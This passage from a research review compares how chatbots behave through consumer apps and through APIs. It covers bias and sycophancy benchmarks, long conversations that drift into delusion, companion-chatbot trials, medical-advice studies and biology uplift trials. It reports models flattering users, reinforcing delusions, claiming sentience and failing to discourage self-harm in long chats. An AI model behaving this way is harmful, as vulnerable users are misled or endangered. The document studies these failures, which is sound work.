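| BBQ: prompts whose answer changed between runs (%) | 13.1 | 14.7 | 19.2 | 21.2 |
| SafetyBench: prompts whose answer changed between runs (%) | 6.4 | 12.3 | 12.8 | 8.4 |

With search off, the app scored nearly three points lower than the API on both benchmarks, close to the average Wang and colleagues found. Only the SafetyBench difference was statistically significant. Search lowered accuracy on both benchmarks for both the app and the API, by 1.5 to 7.9 points, and the API's SafetyBench accuracy fell so far that the app scored higher. Turning on a single feature could therefore affect accuracy more than the choice between the app and the API.

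The two studies contradict each other on BBQ. With search off, Wang and colleagues found that GPT 5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better in the app than through the API, while Encarnación and colleagues found that it did 2.8 points worse. Wang's team used paid business accounts and a random sample of questions, while Encarnación's team stayed logged out and used the same number of questions from each bias category. Either difference, or chance, could explain the disagreement. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked chatbots to rate a pseudo-scientific claim, and the direction of the gap also varied between models, so 3.4 points should not be treated as a fixed penalty for using an app.

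A model often gives different answers to the same question, so some disagreement between routes is inevitable. Encarnación and colleagues accounted for this by comparing pairs of responses from the same route and from different routes. On BBQ with search off, two API runs disagreed 9% of the time, two app runs 10%, and one run from each route 13%. Changing the route therefore added some disagreement, but most of the 13% would have occurred anyway. Their test of whether one route was less consistent overall fell just short of statistical significance.

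The two routes differed much more in the sources they cited. Of all the web pages cited for a prompt, only 4% appeared on both routes. But the study doesn't report how much repeated searches on the same route overlap. Pu and colleagues measured this with a later ChatGPT model and found that repeated searches on one route shared only about 17% of their pages, compared with 11% across routes. So a good part of the mismatch probably comes from search results varying each time a prompt is run.

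Accuracy scores also don't measure how much the user gets to read. On SafetyBench with search off, 39% of answers through the API gave only the chosen option, compared with 1.5% in the app, where nearly every answer came with an explanation. An explanation may help a user spot a mistake, or it may make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Whether the model is really the same

Nobody outside the companies can confirm that the app and the API run the same weights. Wang and colleagues matched each app to the closest model name in the provider's documentation, and they call this a central limitation of their study. If the app runs a compressed or newer version, part of the gap comes from differences between the models.

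The cause of the gap between the app and the API matters a great deal for whether an interface can change risk while the model stays the same, though it hardly matters to app users, who get worse answers than the published scores suggest either way. The system-prompt experiment is stronger evidence on this question than the comparison between the API and the app, because the team used the same API model names with and without the added instructions, and the AITA scores still moved by up to 30 points.

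Wang and colleagues checked some other explanations. Accuracy on BBQ did not differ significantly between accounts with the same provider, and the time of day made almost no difference. Their descriptions of the BBQ runs conflict. In the main text, they describe a fresh chat for every question, while in an appendix they describe 200 questions sent one after another in the same conversation. But when they repeated the test with fresh chats for two systems, the scores changed by less than a point.

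The tests also ran each app with memory and tools switched off, which is a rather unusual setup. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes much of what makes an app different from the API. None of the benchmarks includes the follow-up questions that people ask in real use.

### Which results bear on safety

A chatbot's mistake on a WinoGrande sentence harms nobody directly. The results on general ability matter mainly for accidental harm, and only if errors on exam questions carry over to the questions people really ask, which these studies don't test. For deliberate misuse, a slightly less capable app might even be a little safer.

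The BBQ results give little reason for alarm about bias, because the gaps were a few points and changed direction between studies. SafetyBench is less relevant than its name suggests, because it tests whether a model can pick the right answer to a question about safety, not whether it behaves safely.

Refusals are the most direct evidence on misuse, but Encarnación and colleagues recorded only six in 4,812 responses, four in the app and two through the API. They argue that a guardrail is useless if a user can get past it by asking again. That would be true of dangerous requests, but these questions were about stereotypes, such as which of two airline passengers, one Muslim and one Christian, was probably going to hijack a plane, so an inconsistent refusal gave away no dangerous information.

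In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) chose prompts more likely to provoke a refusal. In October 2025 they sent 100 sensitive statements, on subjects including religion, hate speech and violence, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 through both the API and the chat app. GPT-4o then rated how far the answers withheld or filtered content. It classed 18% of the answers from each app as moderated, compared with 9% from Gemini's API and 13% from GPT-5's.

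A separate classifier also found the apps stricter, but its rates were 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs, so the two methods very likely measured different things. The human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on moderation less than half the time. The study tested each statement only once through each route, and the difference for ChatGPT was five answers out of 100. It is plausible that companies filter their consumer apps more heavily, but this study is only weak evidence for it.

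The sycophancy result is the strongest sign of a safety problem. Six of the seven systems were 8 to 28 points more sycophantic in the app than through the API, and people bring their quarrels and personal decisions to the app. Still, the AITA posts were other people's stories, a program sent them, and nobody acted on the replies. To know whether the difference does harm, researchers would have to follow real users who took the advice.

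## Long personal conversations in the chat app

The AITA test scores a chatbot's single reply to one quarrel, but people who use a chat app for company or support may talk to it every day for months. Some have come to believe that they were uncovering hidden truths or that the chatbot was conscious. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a clinical overview of these cases, finds that most began with harmless everyday use and drifted gradually. The cases are popularly called "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis.

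The formula for accidental harm treats each use as a separate event with its own chance of error. That works for exam questions, but in a long conversation one bad reply can make another more likely. An interface that encourages long conversations could therefore raise the error rate as well as the number of uses, and single-question tests would not detect the higher rate.

### How one reply affects the next

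A language model keeps no record of a conversation by itself. The app sends the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model's past replies become part of its input. Suppose the tenant asks whether the landlord is listening through the smoke alarm. If this is the first message, the chatbot will probably suggest that a low battery is causing the noises. It is more likely to agree with the tenant's suspicion after sixty messages in which it has agreed that the noises are odd and praised the tenant's attention to detail.

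OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

Other app features could add to the effect. With memory on, opening a new chat no longer gives a fresh start. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a paper on teenagers who rely too much on companion chatbots, warns that remembered details and a shared history can deepen emotional bonds, and that a stable personality can intensify attachment. Unlimited turns also matter, because they let a conversation continue past the point when a friend would need to sleep.

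Chat logs are consistent with this account but don't prove it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to last much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who would have talked for hours anyway may have prompted it. Because everyone in the sample reported harm, the logs can't show how common such harm is.

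The same paper mentions seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, which allege dependency, delusions and suicide. Even if the allegations were proven, it might still be unclear whether the model or the app around it was at fault.

### Twenty turns through the API and the app

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues compared the two routes in such conversations. They used 14 opening messages about conspiracies, apparent mania, pseudo-science and similar subjects. In one, the user had slept for two hours, felt that the lifts were responding to them, and wanted a plan for the day. Another AI model, Kimi K2, played the user and was told to be trusting and to let itself be led into delusional thinking, but not to start it.

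The team ran each opening with GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the API and the app, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Research assistants pasted the messages into the app by hand. Two of the assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours and four protective ones, scoring each instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table gives the average total per reply.

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
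|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All protective behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, with 1.7 times the harmful behaviour and about a fortieth of the referrals to help. GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app, but its gap in harmful behaviour is smaller than the standard error of either score and could easily be chance, since each column covers only 14 conversations. The GPT-4o gap is harder to attribute to chance, and it is the opposite of the AITA results, where most systems were more sycophantic in the app.

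The choice of model affected harmful behaviour more than the choice between the app and the API. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut harmful behaviour by 69% in the app and by 85% through the API.

GPT-4o's advantage in the app also faded as the conversations went on, so a five-turn test would have made the app look considerably safer than it was. After about the fifteenth turn, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated the drama about as much on both routes. In the app, it referred people to help most often at the fourth turn and less often after that, while GPT-5 did so more often towards the end. One research assistant noted that GPT-4o recommended professional help in the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh.

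The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation between their scores of 0.41 across the eight separate behaviours and 0.52 for the harmful and protective totals. They agreed most on referrals to help (0.68), which are easy to recognise, and had almost no agreement on harmful advice (0.09). The finding on referrals is therefore fairly solid, unlike the one on harmful advice. Kirgis and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade every reply, and their main results stayed the same whichever grader they used.

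As in the benchmark studies, the app and the API may not have been running the same model. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API versions in the test matched the models then in ChatGPT. But OpenAI had announced that the app might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, and there was no sign that the API did this. One research assistant said that GPT-4o seemed more like GPT-5 in one of the app conversations. If the app was switching models, its users were still safer, but the test was partly comparing different models.

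The API models could also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results with mid-August results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark that supplied their openings. GPT-4o scored about the same on both dates. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as protective behaviour in August, but clearly more protective than harmful behaviour in October. Since GPT-4o's scores held steady, a difference in method is unlikely to explain the change, and OpenAI probably updated GPT-5 without changing its name. Researchers could easily mistake an update of that size for an effect of the interface.

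The audit measured how chatbots reply to a simulated user instructed never to end the conversation. The team also used temporary chats, which switch memory off, so the results don't show the effect of memory, one of the features most likely to matter.

### Longer histories and memory

Twenty turns is short compared with the conversations in the chat logs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of real conversations, using 589 excerpts from 18 people who had experienced delusions. The study gave each model the transcript up to one of the user's messages, recorded its reply, and then returned to the original transcript for the next message. Every model therefore responded to the same history, so their replies can be compared directly.

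GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 50% of its replies, compared with 16% for GPT-5.4. In excerpts where discouraging harm was the appropriate response, the share of replies that did so ranged from 5% for a small Qwen model to 63% for GPT-5.4. These differences come from the models themselves, since all of them received the same history in the same way. Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o, for example, did worse on delusions than the older GPT-4 Turbo.

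The team then added earlier messages from the same conversations. Adding 350 messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of this increase could be because longer transcripts contain more bad replies for the model to copy. After allowing for that, Moore and colleagues found that an extra 100 messages added about four percentage points to delusion-related behaviour and six to behaviour such as expressing affection, with no clear effect on sycophancy. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 changed delusion-related behaviour by about 35 points, far more than 100 extra messages did.

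When the researchers reran GPT-4o on these excerpts, it behaved much better than the chatbots in the original conversations, where 86% of replies showed delusion-related behaviour. They suggest that system prompts, memory or a different version of the model may have made the original replies worse. But they had chosen the excerpts because those replies were harmful, so a rerun would look milder even if nothing else had changed. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the app made the replies worse.

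*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether memory of a user makes models overly agreeable. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal quarrels, with and without a memory profile drawn from each student's conversations. The profile raised the rate of overly agreeable answers by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

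In this experiment, an interface feature changed how a fixed model behaved, and hidden updates could not explain the change, as they might in comparisons with the app. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three add-on memory systems and also found that they may increase sycophancy. But the same feature affected some models and not others, so the problem depends on both the feature and the model. A company could fix it by limiting what the memory stores or by training the model to disagree with users it has a lot of information about.

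OpenAI has tried to make its models more reliable in long conversations. According to The Decoder, the company reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further updates for risks that emerge over time.

### Voice, personality and time spent

Testing how a model replies to a transcript doesn't show how the reply affects people, who may ignore a sycophantic answer. Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial with people (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, non-personal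 topics or a free choice of topic.

The people using voice did slightly better than those using text, even though voice is the most human-like version. The table shows the estimated differences from text, adjusted for starting scores and time spent. Negative numbers are better.

| | Neutral voice | Engaging voice |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (scale of 1 to 4) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Emotional dependence (scale of 1 to 5) | −0.07 | −0.11 |
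| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 |

All six differences were statistically significant but very small. The type of conversation had similarly small effects. Compared with a free choice of topic, personal topics raised loneliness by 0.03 and lowered dependence by 0.06. The advantages of voice shrank among heavy users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

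Each of the two voice versions had its own system prompt, one more professional and the other more expressive, so the trial changed the framing as well as the sound. Text conversations were more emotional than spoken ones. People disclosed more about themselves in text, perhaps because typing is more private than speaking aloud, and the text chatbot gave more empathetic replies.

Time spent was more consistently associated with bad outcomes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more because of it. Fang and colleagues say they cannot establish causation.

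The random assignment does show that the interface affected time spent. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice, about 40% more than with text. If longer use causes harm, adjusting for time removes part of the harm that voice does, so the table makes voice look better than it is. This problem mostly disappears if longer use is only a symptom of loneliness. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight overall fall in loneliness during the month might have happened anyway.

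*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial from later in 2025, in which 2,028 UK adults talked to versions of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions joked, claimed feelings and showed interest in the user, while others were cold and formal. The researchers also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or politics, and whether the model had access to their earlier chats.

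The chatbot's personality clearly affected attachment. On scales of 0 to 100, the friendlier versions raised people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points, their wish for AI companionship in future by about 6, and their sense of being understood by 10. But the appeal of these versions wore off over the month. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a friendly version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, and the most extreme friendliness put people off.

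None of this measurably affected mental health or loneliness within the month. People who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Participants easily noticed the chatbot's memory, but surprisingly, it had no clear effect on their health or on how much they enjoyed the conversations. It made the chatbot seem about 3 points more like a friend. Jain's team measured sycophancy in what models wrote, not how readers felt, so the two results don't contradict each other. Memory might also matter more after a year of use than after 21 short sessions.

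Kirk and colleagues set the personality by adjusting the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. This method leaves the weights unchanged but intervenes inside the model, which an app's settings don't do, so the personality result is not purely an interface effect. They chose it because users can talk a chatbot out of a personality set by a prompt, so a system prompt might well have a weaker effect.

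A third trial found little harm from the commercial companion app Replika. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to either use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. People who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones.

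*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a survey covering a longer period, suggests the opposite. Researchers questioned users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, so the researchers had to correct statistically for the missing people. They also had not assigned anyone to keep using the app.

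All three trials tested adults from the general population, mostly for a few minutes a day. They are good evidence that brief daily use does little harm on average over a month. They are much weaker evidence about someone who is already unwell and talks through the night, which is closer to the cases in the chat logs. Such people are rare enough that a trial of 2,000 could easily miss the effect on them, and deliberately exposing them to the risk would be unethical. None of the trials randomly assigned people to short or long sessions, so the effect of unlimited turns on users remains untested.

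### Character.AI's restriction for minors

Character.AI decided to restrict minors' chats without waiting for that evidence. On 29 October 2025 it announced that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and that it would limit their chat time until then (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). The decision followed several lawsuits alleging that the company had endangered children (Nolan, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, 2025). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes the restriction as applying from 25 November.

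The restriction changes the interface without fixing the model's faults. If it works, minors will have no open-ended conversations with the model, whatever its error rate. This is reasonable when nobody knows how to make a model safe over thousands of messages, but it also takes away any comfort that teenagers got from the characters.

An age limit also depends on knowing who is a minor. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks the day after the limit was announced, though child safety advocates praised the decision. Teenagers can keep full access by passing as adults, or they can open another app. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 68% of UK adults who had used AI for company or emotional support had used a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a dedicated companion.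 If teenagers are similar, a ban on one companion app covers a small part of the problem.

The announcement and the early press coverage came before the ban took effect, so they contain no evidence on whether it helped. Character.AI could count how many blocked users came back with an adult's birth date. Outside researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after November 2025, since the two groups are alike in most ways but only the younger one lost access. The researchers would need to ask about use of all chatbots, because teenagers who stopped using Character.AI could have switched to another one.

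## Medical advice: why people using a model did worse than the model alone

The benchmark studies sent a finished question to both the API and the app. Someone who feels ill has to write the question, often without knowing which symptoms matter, and then decide what to do with the answer. In a large trial of medical advice, people lost most of the benefit of the models' diagnostic ability in these two steps.

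### The trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 UK adults on ten medical scenarios that doctors had written. One described a young man with a severe headache after a night out, another a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what the condition might be and choose what to do, such as calling an ambulance, seeing a GP or staying at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used its usual sources, mainly Google. The researchers also tested the models alone by giving them the full scenarios.

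| | Model alone | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure, so the models gave them no uplift on average.

People using a model scored about 60 percentage points lower than the model alone at identifying the condition, but only 12 points lower at choosing the course of action. The course of action matters more for safety, since someone who goes to hospital without knowing what is wrong can still get a diagnosis there. Even if users had passed on every detail and followed every recommendation, they would have chosen the wrong course of action in about 44% of cases, because the models did. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested in The Star's *Health advice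 from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that models make such errors because they learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and get much less experience of the free-form decisions that doctors learn to make in practice.

Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford University, told the same reporters that people may talk differently about their own health than about a made-up case. They can feel where it hurts instead of having to read about it, but they may also be frightened or play down their symptoms. It is hard to guess which effect is larger.

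### Where the information was lost

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to the journal's press release, *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (Nature Asia, 2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information and sometimes got misleading or incorrect information back. The Star attributes about half of the mistakes to users. If that share comes from the same 30 conversations, the sample is so small that the true figure could easily be a third or two thirds.

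In one conversation, a participant asked about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out where the pain was and how often it came, details that would probably have led the model to suggest gallstones.

Two other participants had the same scenario, a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o recommended going to the emergency room. The other didn't say how the headache had started, and GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended rest in a dark room. It seems unfair to call this user error, because the second person had mentioned both the stiff neck and the sensitivity to light, and a doctor would have asked how the headache started, but GPT-4o didn't.

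Users also had trouble with the model's replies. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) explains that replies often mixed good and bad recommendations, which users struggled to tell apart. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) reports that some participants misunderstood or ignored the chatbot's guidance.

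None of these losses has to be very large to produce the overall result. Suppose the user reaches the correct answer only if three steps succeed: the user describes the problem, the model interprets the description, and the user picks out the right suggestion. If each step fails 29% of the time, accuracy falls from the model's 94.9% to about 34%. The real failure rates probably differ between steps.

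### Why exams and simulated patients did not predict this

A medical exam question gives the patient's age, history and main symptoms, and its author has already chosen the relevant facts. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that models can identify what to ask when a fact is missing, but that their training gives them no objective to do so. They learn to continue text and to produce answers people like, and neither objective teaches them to notice what the text leaves out.

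Doctors fill these gaps by taking a history, which is a large part of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new patients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched their final diagnosis.

Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients, usually played by another language model, didn't predict the failures with real people either, though in principle they should test history-taking. One likely reason is that a simulated patient reads the whole reply and answers the questions in it. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Sayres, Hao and colleagues watched people discuss their own health with prototypes of a Google chatbot that asks for more detail. When the prototype gave long answers with questions in varying places, only one person in ten answered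 the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one thought they were rhetorical. In an earlier round with shorter answers, nearly everyone had replied.

### The same health questions through the API and ChatGPT

Follow-up questions also depend on the access route. In April 2026, Pu and colleagues took 50 questions that patients had posted on a medical website and sent each one three times to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, through both the API and ChatGPT. They used fresh chats without memory and an empty system prompt on the API. GPT-5.4 had web search on in both routes. In August they tested GPT-5.3 again in ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health mode, with the 42 questions that activated it.

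| Average per reply | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT | GPT-5.3, ChatGPT Health | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 268 | 377 | 373 | 425 | 451 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Replies asking for more information (%) | 54 | 76 | 91 | 77 | 52 |
| Clinical concepts added | 5.9 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 | 6.7 |
| Levels of care named | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 |

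GPT-5.3's responses included requests for more information more often in ChatGPT than through the API, while GPT-5.4's included them more often through the API. A researcher who tested GPT-5.4 only through the API would have badly overestimated how often ChatGPT users get these requests.

The medical content changed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests, treatments and referrals that each answer mentioned but the patient's question did not. For GPT-5.3, two answers from the same route shared about 65% of these items, and answers from different routes shared 62%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 62% and 59%. The levels of care named in the answers, from self-care to calling an ambulance, did not differ significantly between routes.

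The audit didn't score the answers for accuracy, so it can't show which route was safer. Each conversation also stopped after one reply, so no patient could have answered a question from the model. The ChatGPT Health results may reflect training as well as the interface, since OpenAI says it trains the models used in health conversations specifically for that purpose.

Memory and personal settings might matter more than anything the audit measured. Pu and colleagues mention a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religion and failed to recommend immediate care for a blood clot in the lung. A test with memory off could not detect such a failure.

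### Whether newer models have closed the gap

The Oxford trial tested models from 2024, and an OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times that the company had since phased out the OpenAI model in the trial. The spokesperson said current ChatGPT models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. This is a reasonable objection to using the trial's percentages today. More follow-up questions should help at the step where participants lost the most information.

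It is less clear that newer models give better advice on what to do. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time. Newer models were no better overall, although reasoning models had improved at recognising cases that people could treat themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, launched in January 2026, gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergencies. Neither test involved users, so these errors are in addition to any caused by users' conversations with the model.

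Hua and colleagues tested whether different instructions could make recent models ask questions before giving advice. In July 2026 they sent four scripted cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through their APIs, with and without a short system prompt. The prompt, which contained no facts about the cases, told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change its assessment of urgency, correct risky plans, recommend a suitable level of care and write a summary for a clinician.

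| Across four cases and three models | No instruction | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions relevant to urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Corrected an unsafe plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

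The system prompt was the only planned difference, so this is a fairly clean example of an interface change altering behaviour. The instruction improved the order of the conversation more reliably than its content. In one case, a patient first blamed food poisoning for vomiting and later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, a dangerous combination. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or medication in the first reply, and with it only one did. The instruction made the least difference in the chest-pain case, where all three models already began with warnings and questions. Each case ran only once per model and condition, and no real patient took part.

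In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 600 people in Germany read a real patient's description of symptoms, chose a course of action, saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app that asks set questions, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among people who saw Ada's advice, but barely changed among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% before and 54.2% after).

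But the researchers entered the symptoms themselves and showed participants only the results, so the trial doesn't test whether Ada's questions get better information from patients. It does show that giving a model complete information may not be enough, since ChatGPT had received the full description. Either its advice was no better than people's first guesses, or it was better and they didn't follow it.

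Sayres and colleagues had people type their own messages to a chatbot designed to ask questions. In the final study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version Google had adapted to seek details. The adapted version asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one, and showed its current best answer in a separate column. Conversations about symptoms averaged 5.0 turns with the adapted version and 3.3 with the ordinary one. People found the adapted version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use next time. The study didn't measure whether they reached the right conclusion, and Google had changed both the model's training and the screen layout.

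The most encouraging result with real patients comes from AMIE, Google's medical interviewing system, which runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. The software around the model tracks possible diagnoses and missing facts, chooses questions to fill the gaps, and summarises the case for the patient to correct before it offers any diagnosis. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an appointment. The final diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the peer-reviewed publication in October.

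AMIE's 90% isn't comparable to the 34.5% in the Oxford trial, because it counts what the system listed rather than what the patient concluded. The clinic had screened out emergencies, and a doctor monitored every chat for safety, though none had to stop one. The treating doctors could see AMIE's list, which may have influenced some final diagnoses. No group of patients used plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the study doesn't show how much the interviewing software added. Still, the study is good evidence that a general-purpose model can get enough information from real patients when the software around it manages the interview.

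So the gap has probably narrowed at the questioning stage, but these studies don't show that people now make better decisions. A larger study could provide better evidence on that. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is a registry entry for a completed study, but it gives no results. In the study, 6,360 adults judged a case before and after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested the models alone on the same cases, so they should be able to measure the gap directly.

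### When the same waste limits misuse

The Oxford participants did no better than the control group, so most of the models' medical knowledge did not help them. Relying on a chatbot instead of calling a doctor can also cause direct harm. A person with a headache and a stiff neck who rests in a dark room may delay urgent treatment by hours, even though the model would have recommended the emergency room if it had been told how the headache began.

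The same weakness makes deliberate misuse less likely to succeed. Someone trying to make a poison may not know which details to give or which of several suggestions to trust, and so may get much less from the model than a specialist could. Trials such as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) examine how far this holds for novices in biology. A chatbot that is good at drawing out missing facts would help patients, but it would also help someone trying to make a poison.

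Developers can partly avoid this trade-off by limiting the help to certain subjects. The instruction that Hua and colleagues wrote covers only physical symptoms, so adding it to a health app would help the model ask patients better questions without making it better at interviewing people about everything else. Training the same behavior into a general-purpose model would need more care.

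## Biology trials: how much of a model's knowledge novices could use

Governments and AI companies worry that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. A benchmark can test whether a model knows the relevant biology, but not whether a novice could get that knowledge out of the model and use it, which is where most people failed in the Oxford medical trial. An *uplift trial* tests the person and the model together. Researchers give one group a model and the internet, give a similar group only the internet, and compare how well the two groups do the same task. Anthropic says it uses this comparison because the internet is the most easily accessible alternative to a model.

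Early trials judged what participants wrote. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with and without a model. The same year, OpenAI gave written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by only 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither increase was statistically significant.

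Models then improved quickly. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Companies had been using poor benchmark scores to help rule out danger. As scores rose, they were losing that evidence, and they didn't know how much a high-scoring model would help a novice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

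Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested how much AI models help novices with real laboratory work and published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked without human guidance four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

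The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers treated three as the core: cell culture (keeping living cells healthy), molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

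The models ran without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. Participants therefore used a more permissive system than the companies' public apps.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
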